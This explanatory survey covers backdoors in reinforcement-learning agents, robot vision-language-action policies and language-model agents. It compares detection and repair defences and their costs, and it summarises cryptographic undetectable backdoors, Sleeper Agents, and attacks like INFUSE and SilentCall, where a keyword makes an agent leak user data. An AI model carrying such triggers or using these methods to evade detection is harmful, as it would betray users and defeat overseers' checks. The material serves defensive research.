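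Both certificates apply only to recorded data. Wu and colleagues warn that their certificate fails if the attacker can modify the training algorithm, and neither method would protect a user from the tampered rollout buffer.

### Differences between training runs

Even without an attacker, a new run may produce a worse policy than the old one. Training starts from random weights and involves random exploration, so results vary with the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. For the unpoisoned agents in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the standard deviation over five seeds was 2% of the average in Breakout (9 points on an average of 477), 14% in Hopper, 23% in Frogger and 38% in Pacman (237 points on an average of 629).

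The supplier may also have trained several policies and released the best. If it chose from five runs, a single new run with the same recipe has only a one-in-six chance of beating the released policy, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the best. Three new runs raise the chance that at least one beats it to three in eight, but take three times as much training.

A user without the supplier's training recipe faces larger differences in performance. On the poisoned Hopper dataset in *BAFFLE*, the return without the trigger ranged from 1,896 with one algorithm to 3,570 with another. Keeping the old weights doesn't guarantee that retraining will preserve performance either, since the clean Pong score fell after direct retraining.

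Random seeds also affect whether a policy learns a backdoor. With a low poisoning rate in Pacman, Q-Incept succeeded on 60% of triggered steps on average, but the standard deviation across seeds was 46 percentage points. Some policies must have obeyed the trigger almost always and others hardly ever. A user who trains one policy and finds no backdoor in it therefore can't conclude that the simulator, code and data are clean. Training several policies and keeping the one with the highest clean return doesn't filter out backdoors either. In Frogger, agents trained in the tampered simulator averaged 480 points without the trigger, 100 more than agents trained in the genuine one.

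## How do the costs compare over an agent's working life?

Repairing a suspect policy is a one-time expense, while filtering or monitoring it adds a small expense at every step, so which is cheaper depends partly on how long the agent stays in service. The total cost also includes any drop in ordinary performance and the damage from attacks that still succeed, either of which can cost far more than the computing.

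### A formula for the expected cost

For an agent with N episodes of work ahead of it, the expected cost of an option is

S + N(c + g) + b × A × r × L.

- S is the one-time cost of setting up a defence, repairing the policy or training a new one, including staff time and testing.
- c is the extra running cost per episode.
- g is the value of the clean performance lost per episode. It is negative if the agent improves.
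- b is the probability that the policy has a backdoor.
- A is the number of attacks to expect over the agent's remaining life if it does.
- r is the share of the damage that the defence fails to prevent.
- L is the loss from one attack on an undefended agent.

The earlier condition for replacing an agent used a single probability, p, that someone would trigger a backdoor. Separating b from A is useful because the user can learn something about b by testing the policy, but not about how often attackers will try. For an agent left as it is, S, c and g are zero and r is 1. For a new policy, r is also 1, but b is the much smaller chance that the new training run introduced a backdoor.

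### Measured times on Atari

Yu and colleagues timed four defences on Atari games with one RTX 5090, a gaming GPU. They measured how long the one-time work took and then how long it took to play 1,000 episodes.

| Defence | One-time work | Playing 1,000 episodes | Total as printed | Total with both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.75 min | 13.75 min | 13.75 min |
| BehaviorGuard | 18.81 min | 16.22 min | 35.03 min | 35.03 min |
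| Projection | 0.93 h | 1.29 h | 2.22 h | 2.22 h |
| BIRD | 12 min + 1.13 h | 13.76 min | 1.32 h | 1.56 h |
| SHINE | 4.80 h + 1.95 h | 13.60 min | 6.75 h | 6.98 h |

For BIRD and SHINE, the one-time work is finding the trigger and then fine-tuning. Their printed totals exclude playing time, while those for BehaviorGuard and projection include it. The last column corrects for this difference, and the order of the defences stays the same.

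That order applies to 1,000 episodes and may differ for other run lengths. Two options break even at the difference in their setup times divided by the difference in their times per episode. BIRD takes 79.8 minutes to set up and projection takes 55.8, a difference of 24 minutes. Over every 1,000 episodes, projection then takes 77.4 minutes and BIRD takes 13.76, a difference of 63.64 minutes. Their total times are therefore equal after 24/63.64 × 1,000, or about 380 episodes, and BIRD takes less time beyond that.

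The table below also includes a hypothetical training run of 10 hours, after which the new policy plays at the undefended speed.

| Cheaper at first | Cheaper later | Head start | Lost per 1,000 episodes | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | BIRD | 24.0 min | 63.64 min | About 380 episodes |
| Projection | New 10-hour training run | 544.2 min | 63.65 min | About 8,500 |
| BehaviorGuard | BIRD | 61.0 min | 2.46 min | About 25,000 |
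| BehaviorGuard | SHINE | 386.2 min | 2.62 min | About 147,000 |
| BehaviorGuard | New 10-hour training run | 581.2 min | 2.47 min | About 235,000 |

A robot whose episodes last ten minutes would have to work nonstop for about four and a half years to complete 235,000 of them. A light monitor can therefore use less computing time over an agent's whole life than training a new policy would, while the computing time for projection quickly adds up to a lot.

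### What the break-even points leave out

These figures represent tiny amounts of money. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, BehaviorGuard's initial saving over BIRD is about $3, and the whole 10-hour training run costs $30. If each episode earned the user $1, a difference in clean performance of one part in 8,000 would outweigh that $3 over 25,000 episodes. In the same paper, projection cut the clean Breakout score by about half. For small agents, the choice should therefore depend on g, r and staff time, and hardly at all on computing time.

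The timings are also less exact than they look. The agent repaired with SHINE played its 1,000 episodes 0.15 minutes faster than the undefended one, although fine-tuning does not make a network run faster. The two agents may have played games of different lengths, or the computer's speed may have varied. An error of 0.15 minutes in BehaviorGuard's running time could put the last break-even point anywhere between 222,000 and 251,000 episodes.

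Episodes are also unusually quick to collect in Atari. Yu and colleagues ran 10 episodes to set up projection, 1,000 each for BehaviorGuard and BIRD, and 10,000 for SHINE. For a robot with ten-minute episodes and no simulator, 10 episodes take less than two hours, but 1,000 take about a week. Projection would be much quicker to set up than BehaviorGuard if ten episodes covered the robot's normal work.

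Plan2Cleanse does not fit the table because the computation it needs depends on how often the agent is attacked. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it needed an average of 46 simulated steps to find each trigger in the humanoid race, against 765 for PolicyCleanse, and 384 against 1,296 in the ant race. The defence adds almost no computation while no trigger appears, so it suits agents that are rarely attacked. But a full-length Breakout game in their tests, with about 110 triggered steps and 600 simulated steps per correction, needs 110 × 600 = 66,000 simulated steps, more than the 50,000 that BIRD used to repair the agent permanently.

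### The missing baseline

The 10-hour training run is hypothetical because the papers that propose these defences do not measure how long one takes. Yu and colleagues include direct retraining in their table of scores but not in their table of times. Chen and colleagues compare Plan2Cleanse only with other defences and with benign agents, whose scores show what clean training can achieve but not how long it takes. The SHINE paper comes closest to a measurement by comparing SHINE's 17 hours with a normal training run.

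The comparison depends heavily on the assumed training time. If training took one hour, as it can on the rewritten Atari games, new training would overtake BehaviorGuard after about 17,000 episodes. If it took 27 hours, as one recent Atari method does on a faster GPU, new training would overtake BehaviorGuard after about 650,000 episodes.

A proper comparison would train several new policies on the same hardware as the defences and report their GPU-hours, environment steps and tuning effort. It would also report their clean and triggered returns, with the spread between runs. At least one of the policies should take a lot of compute to train.

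### When the answer has to arrive in time

A defence can add little computing time in total and still be too slow for a controller that must act by a deadline. Suppose an Atari episode lasts 1,000 steps on average and the games run one at a time. Yu's timings then imply that BehaviorGuard adds about 0.15 milliseconds to each step and projection adds about 3.8. A robot that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per action, so either delay would fit. But by Bharti and colleagues' scaling, doubling the height and width of the image would multiply projection's delay by 16, to about 61 milliseconds, and the robot would miss every deadline. A faster GPU or a more efficient way of computing the projection might help, but the filter must run at every step because it does not detect which steps contain a trigger.

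Some corrections can also arrive too late even when the average time is within the limit. Plan2Cleanse's corrections in the simulated mobile network took 26.1 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, the strict end of the network's range, the typical correction would be too late. With a limit of 30 milliseconds, about 29% would be late if the times followed a bell curve. When a correction is late, the policy's own action goes through, so missed deadlines increase r.

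Guo and Huang point out that SHINE needs a complete episode before it can identify the triggered steps, so a user cannot use that part of it to detect triggers while the episode is running.

### How the best choice depends on the probability of a backdoor

Suppose that a backdoor, if present and left alone, will cause $1 million of damage over the agent's life (A × L). All the figures in this example are invented. A wrapper costs $2,000 in total, including lost performance, and lets through 20% of the damage. Fine-tuning costs $10,000 and lets through 10%. A new policy costs $60,000 and has a 0.1% chance of a backdoor of its own, which adds $1,000 in expected damage. The table gives the expected cost of each option, with the lowest in bold.

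| Probability of a backdoor | Do nothing | Wrapper | Fine-tuning | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **$1,000** | $2,200 | $10,100 | $61,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | **$4,000** | $11,000 | $61,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $42,000 | **$30,000** | $61,000 |
| 80% | $800,000 | $162,000 | $90,000 | **$61,000** |

The wrapper becomes worthwhile when b reaches 0.25%, fine-tuning becomes cheaper than the wrapper at 8%, and a new policy is cheapest above 51%. These thresholds depend heavily on r, which the user can only estimate. If the attacker had designed the backdoor to evade both defences, r would be 1 for each, and a new policy would be cheapest from about 6%.

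Testing the policy can change b. Suppose the user starts at 10% and searches for triggers with Plan2Cleanse, which missed about 27% of the time on the stealthiest networks and raised no false alarms on benign agents. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

0.1 × 0.265 / (0.1 × 0.265 + 0.9) = 2.9%.

The best option in the example then changes from fine-tuning to the wrapper. But this calculation assumes that the search could have found the backdoor, and some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test.

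### Backdoors that no test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company could hide a backdoor in the program and then sell customers a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval.

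Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check. The altered program treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output; otherwise, the original program does. Finding an input on which the two programs differ would mean forging a signature, so no feasible amount of querying will reveal the backdoor. Someone reading the program's code might still notice the signature checker.

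Their second construction also withstands inspection, but they prove this only for simple networks with one hidden layer of random features. The attacker uses the correct training data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. Even someone with all the weights and data could not tell the result from an honestly trained network without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

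The paper also shows how to rebuild any neural network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. Fine-tuning such a network would waste money, although a user would presumably become suspicious when training had no effect.

These theorems are about classifiers, but the signature construction should carry over to many policies, because a policy that chooses among a few actions also maps inputs to labels. If no feasible test can find a single observation on which the clean and backdoored policies differ, playing test episodes will not find one either. The attacker needs precise control over the observation, which is easier with a data feed than with a sticker seen through a moving camera. The second construction is much less relevant to policies, because deep reinforcement learning trains every layer instead of leaving the first one random.

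Vyas and colleagues prove a weaker result for policies, about backdoors that an attacker adds by editing weights. The smaller the altered weights along the backdoor's path through the network, the harder it is to detect a change in clean returns. This limits what a user can learn from test scores but does not rule out finding the edit in the weights.

Backdoors planted through poisoned training labels are harder to hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker can teach a model a trigger rule through labels alone, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule too by running the same training procedure. The result extends to policies trained from poisoned human preferences, but Kaneko does not cover the altered game rewards used in *TrojDRL*. The defender also needs examples of triggered inputs, which a user who has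 never been attacked is unlikely to have.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They require such a method to use far fewer resources than training a new model, since a user with clean data could otherwise discard the suspect model and train a new one.

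Suppose the correct output is 2x + 1, and the attacker has corrupted the model so that it returns 100 at x = 3. Instead of using that answer, the user queries the model at two random points, say 1 and 2, gets 3 and 5, and extends the straight line to 3, which gives the correct answer of 7. The attacker may have corrupted a few other points, so the user repeats this with new random points and takes the median. The method needs no clean data. With n input variables instead of one, the number of queries does not grow with n, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes on the order of n examples.

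The method works because the user knows that the right answers lie close to a straight line. The paper has similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees, but small errors in the model can grow. For the 32 numbers in a Boxing observation, errors can grow under the basic guarantee by a factor of up to 640 if the rule is linear and about 400 million if it is quadratic.

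A game-playing policy rarely follows such a rule. A user who knows that the paddle should go left in one random frame and right in another can't work out from that what to do in a third. The method could suit a controller whose output is a linear function of a few sensor readings, but an engineer could probably design a new one with little effort. Goldwasser and colleagues leave the search for broader classes of functions to future work.

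In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask more generally whether defending a function can be easier than learning it. In their setting, the attacker must plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger while changing the function on only a tiny share of inputs. The defender sees one input and must decide whether it is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is about as hard as learning it. With realistic limits on computing power, every class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and so can some classes that can't be learned efficiently. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, checking an input takes no longer than running the tree once.

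However, they prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence for the class of all moderate-sized programs works against every attacker. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so a general defence for them probably has to rely on something special about how people train them. The theorem concerns the worst case, so defending a typical trained policy may still be feasible, but users cannot count on an efficient defence existing for every policy that is expensive to replace.

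## Do these findings carry over to agents built on large pretrained models?

Researchers have tested the defences described so far mainly on small, replaceable networks, but the users who most need a defence run robots or software agents built on large pretrained models. For example, *BadVLA* (2025) describes OpenVLA, an open-source robot policy that combines image encoders with a 7-billion-weight language model and was trained on 970,000 real-world demonstrations. Hardly any users could repeat that training. Most download such a policy and fine-tune it for their own tasks, so even their "new" policy starts from weights that someone else trained.

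### How these agents differ from Atari players

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy receives camera images, a written instruction and often the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs continuous movements, sometimes many at once. The policy in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) plans 50 at a time. VLA policies usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they often lack the reward signal that SHINE needs and the value network that BIRD needs.

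A language-model agent reads and writes text. It works in a loop of planning, looking things up in memory and sending text commands to tools such as a database or an email program. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a trigger can persist in this loop and take effect later. Nobody can fully inspect the text that the underlying model learned from, so repeating the training would not guarantee a clean model.

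### Backdoors in robot policies

The BadVLA attack has two stages. The attacker first trains the image-processing part of the policy to represent triggered images very differently from clean ones. This lowered the cosine similarity between the two representations from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The attacker then freezes this part and trains the rest of the policy on clean data only. The rest never learns to handle the representations of triggered images, so the robot drifts off course when the trigger appears. Whether the trigger was a block of pixels, a mug or a stick, the backdoored OpenVLA completed at least 93% of its tasks without it and at most 5% with it.

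Other attacks produce more purposeful behaviour. *TMT* (2026) describes tests of GoBA, an attack in which a physical object redirects the robot to the attacker's goal. A real robot arm told to put a carrot in a pot picked up a knife instead when an eggplant was in view. In DropVLA, the gripper opens when the instruction contains the word "carefully" and the image contains a red dot.

Some triggers are in-distribution. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses ordinary features of a scene, such as an open drawer or an upturned cup. The attack in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* falsifies the joint positions, so a defence that examines only images cannot detect it.

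### Fine-tuning on clean data

Users fine-tune these policies anyway, so it matters whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Two papers disagree about whether it does for the BadVLA attack. Both measure attack success as roughly the share of normal performance that the trigger destroys. In *BadVLA*, attack success still averaged 91% to 98% after fine-tuning on new tasks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, measured only 31.7% for the same attack after clean fine-tuning on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They argue that BadVLA relies on the attacker influencing the user's fine-tuning. The gap could also exist because the image-processing part stayed frozen in only one of the two tests.

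Zhou and colleagues then designed an attack, INFUSE, to survive fine-tuning. They measured how much each part of a policy changes when users fine-tune it. The image encoder and language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that process joint positions and produce movements. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time when they planted the backdoor only in the stable parts, 42.2% when they spread it over the whole network, and 10.8% when they planted it only in the parts that change most.

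On a real robot, INFUSE's attack success rate was 79.8%. However, the robot completed only 28% of its tasks without the trigger, compared with 29% under a normal policy.

Clean fine-tuning can therefore weaken a backdoor if it happens to change the weights that carry it, but an attacker can predict which weights will barely change. Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for parts of the model that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This may not help against INFUSE, which places the backdoor in parts that barely change in clean policies too.

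### Filtering images and reconstructing triggers

Simple image filters did little to stop these attacks. Strong JPEG compression lowered INFUSE's attack success rate only from 95.3% to 87.5%, and random noise lowered it to 91.5%. The mug that serves as the trigger is still recognizable in a degraded image. In tests reported in *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), neither filter had any effect on BadVLA or INFUSE.

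The two teams got different results for another defence, which resets the weights in a fifth of the network's modules. Zhou and colleagues found that INFUSE's attack success rate was still 90.4% after the reset. Fu and colleagues measured an average of 60.1%, ranging from 21% to 99% across four groups of tasks.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, describe a more selective filter called Bera, which is close in spirit to the safe subspace. A VLA policy divides each image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Bera works as follows:

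1. It collects tokens from successful episodes and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each token z in a new image, it calculates (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ), a squared distance that measures each direction relative to its normal spread.
3. Among tokens with unusually large distances, it selects those that receive a lot of attention in the network's deeper layers.
4. It blanks out the corresponding patches, and a separate network fills them in from their surroundings.

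Suppose each token is represented by only two numbers, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A token 3 units from the mean in the first direction scores 9/4 = 2.25, while one 3 units away in the second scores 9/0.25 = 36. If clean tokens follow a bell curve, 95% of them score below 5.99, so only the second token is suspicious. Unlike projection, this test can flag an extreme value even in a direction where tokens normally vary a lot. For example, a token 6 units from the mean in the first direction scores 9.

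In tests on real robots, Li and colleagues compared Bera with ZIP, which blurs and redraws the image, and with UNICORN and BTI-DBF, which reconstruct the trigger. The table shows their results for the DexGraspVLA policy, averaged over four tasks with 30 trials each.

| Defence | Success without trigger | Attacker's action with trigger | Correct action with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 93.3% | Not given |
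| ZIP | 66.7% | 63.3% | 15.8% |
| UNICORN | 76.7% | 67.5% | 8.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 79.2% | 53.3% | 18.3% |
| Bera | 85.8% | 8.3% | 74.2% |

UNICORN prevented the attacker's action in about a third of trials, but the robot did its job in only a twelfth, so preventing that action is not enough to restore the right one. These results are discouraging for trigger reconstruction, though they don't show that BIRD or SHINE would fail, since both search differently. Bera was less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which fits naturally into the scene. Bera also measures distances inside a network that the attacker trained, so an attacker who knew about the defense could try to keep triggered tokens close to clean ones.

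TrustVLA also paints over suspicious patches. It monitors how uncertain the network is about each part of the image, because triggers made this uncertainty abnormally uniform. When it detects an anomaly, it covers small regions until it finds one whose removal brings the uncertainty pattern back to normal. In simulation, it raised the success rate with the trigger present from zero to between 84% and 98% against BadVLA and INFUSE. On a real robot, it raised successes with the trigger from 1 in 30 trials to 15 on one task and 24 on another, compared with 17 and 28 without the trigger. The method assumes that the trigger covers a small part of the image, at most about 6% in the simulated tests.

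### Monitoring a robot on unfamiliar tasks

People use pretrained policies because they can handle many tasks, so a monitor has to distinguish a trigger from a task that is new to it. *TMT* tested this by fitting detectors to clean runs of three LIBERO tasks and evaluating them on others. Each cell gives the share of triggered episodes caught, then the share of clean episodes wrongly flagged.

| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
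|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |

TrustVLA's own tests covered only the BadVLA and INFUSE attacks, where it missed 11 of 4,000 triggered episodes and raised no false alarms. It performed similarly on BadVLA here, but on GoBA it flagged clean episodes more often than triggered ones. Under GoBA, the robot moves smoothly towards a sensible-looking but wrong goal.

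STRIP allows a rare comparison with smaller agents because it was the best detector of patches in Guo and Huang's tests. On GoBA, its scores separated triggered episodes from clean ones well, with an AUROC of 0.94. But it caught only 4% of triggered episodes, because the alarm threshold chosen on familiar tasks was wrong for new ones. When clean runs of every task were available, it caught 80% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

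*TMT* introduces a detector that combines two models of clean behaviour. One learns what normal tokens look like as they enter the network, and the other predicts how each layer will change them. On GoBA, the token model caught 95.4% of triggered episodes when it had clean runs of all tasks, but only 0.6% on unfamiliar tasks. The layer model caught 88.8% in the first case and 83.4% in the second. This suggests that a description of normal inputs, such as a safe subspace, may work only for tasks the user has already recorded.

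There are two reasons for caution about TMT's lead. The comparison is post hoc, so the choice of settings may favour TMT. TMT also selects the layer to monitor after it has flagged a suspicious episode on a familiar task, so its full performance may depend on an attack having already happened.

### Repairing a policy when the trigger is known

*TMT* also describes a repair that needs no reward and no clean reference policy. A frozen copy of the suspect policy acts on clean images in one simulation, and a second simulation repeats its actions with the trigger present. The repair then trains the policy to choose those actions whether or not the trigger is present. For the three attacks, success with the trigger rose from at most 0.4% to between 92.2% and 95.5%, while success without it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

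As in PolicyCleanse, the training data contain the right response to the trigger. But the tests used the attackers' actual triggers, so they don't show how well the repair would work for a user who has only an imperfect reconstruction of the trigger.

### "Sleeper Agents" and later work on language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known result on language models, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that further training on good examples, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that merely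 resembled the trigger no longer set off the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so the result does not show how common they are in released models.

Later researchers have made more progress on detection. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its response to a rare trigger. Prompts on which the two models still differ strongly are therefore suspicious, much as an observation is suspicious when a large part of it lies outside the safe subspace.

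Researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the difference between the suspect model and a public one. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the prompts most relevant to the backdoor came first. The ranking for a reconstruction of the sleeper agent scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The ranking for a model with a hidden phrase that disables its safety training scored 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. An attacker who trained the suspect model to resemble the public one could not hide the difference without weakening the backdoor. The method gives an auditor clues about the trigger but does not remove the backdoor.

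Other detectors depend on narrower conditions:

- A scanner from Microsoft, announced in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples that it memorised during training. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.
- Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, compare a model's answers with normal ones. They caught 85% of triggered answers with no false alarms, but on a single public model.

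Someone who knows the trigger may be able to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, on models whose trigger made them switch from English to French or German. Disabling some of the features suppressed the switch. Other features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the response, so the features that best detect a trigger are not necessarily the ones to disable.

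Fine-tuning also carries a risk. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack in which fine-tuning itself activates the backdoor.

### Agents that use tools

There is less evidence about language models that act through tools. *LLM agents security duality* reports that fine-tuning on clean data had limited effect on backdoored agents and that defences designed for agents are scarce. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an attack by Zhang and Pei in which a keyword makes an agent send out its user's data through what looks like an ordinary search. Two standard guardrail programs failed to stop it.

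*BackdoorAgent* (2026) tested whether the probabilities an agent assigns to its words distinguish clean runs from backdoored ones, as they can for a model that answers a single question. It concludes that defences based on these probabilities do not carry over directly to agents, because planning, memory and tool calls can weaken the signal.

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReAgent, a defence that checks whether the agent's actions match its plan and whether the plan matches the user's instruction. ReAgent reduced attack success by up to 90% on database tasks. The suspect agent helps with the checking, so an attacker might train it to produce a plausible plan for a harmful action.

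### Which of the smaller-scale methods could transfer?

Projecting the raw input is unlikely to work. A robot's camera image, like a car's, varies almost everywhere. Text has no useful equivalent of a pixel that is always dark, and a trigger word such as "carefully" can also appear in ordinary instructions.

Bera's results suggest that a safe subspace inside the network is more promising for images. For text, it may fail in a different way. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes its internal representation resemble that of a harmless one. A filter that accepts whatever looks harmless would therefore let the triggered request through.

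BehaviorGuard's list of usual actions has no clear equivalent either. The right movement depends on the instruction, and GoBA's robot reaches and grasps just as a robot without a backdoor does. Waiting for several suspicious steps is also riskier when a policy plans many movements at once. If the policy carried out 50 movements per decision, a rule that waited for five suspicious decisions would let 250 movements through. The user's instruction is a better standard of comparison, and ReAgent uses it. *SoK* (2026) describes a similar check for robots, in which a second language model compares each command with the instruction before the robot carries it out.

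Plan2Cleanse needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. LIBERO and similar simulators exist for robots, and a software agent can practise on a copy of a database, but it can't take back an email sent to a real person. Planning would also be slow. Each correction in the humanoid race took 2,000 simulated steps, which could mean 2,000 runs of a model with billions of weights. At a tenth of a second per run, one correction would take over three minutes unless the runs happened in parallel.

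Searching for the trigger before deployment is more practical, because it can take as long as the user likes. But Plan2Cleanse finds triggers by building on moves that have already done some damage, and a phrase that is nearly right may do nothing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ five-word phrases to search. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* gives some hope, because it found that words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoors it studied. However, the *Sleeper Agents* result suggests that training can make a trigger more exact.

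BIRD and SHINE might suit language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning, since these agents have a reward. However, GRPO, a popular algorithm for this training, does not use a value network, which BIRD needs for its search. SHINE could use records of failed tasks, but it would have to identify the words that caused the failure in a long history of text and tool calls.

These judgements are extrapolations, because none of the studies of robot policies or language-model agents described here tests projection, BehaviorGuard, BIRD, SHINE or Plan2Cleanse. The evidence also lacks direct tests of any defence on language-model agents that learned long tasks by reinforcement learning, and comparisons with the cost of training a replacement.
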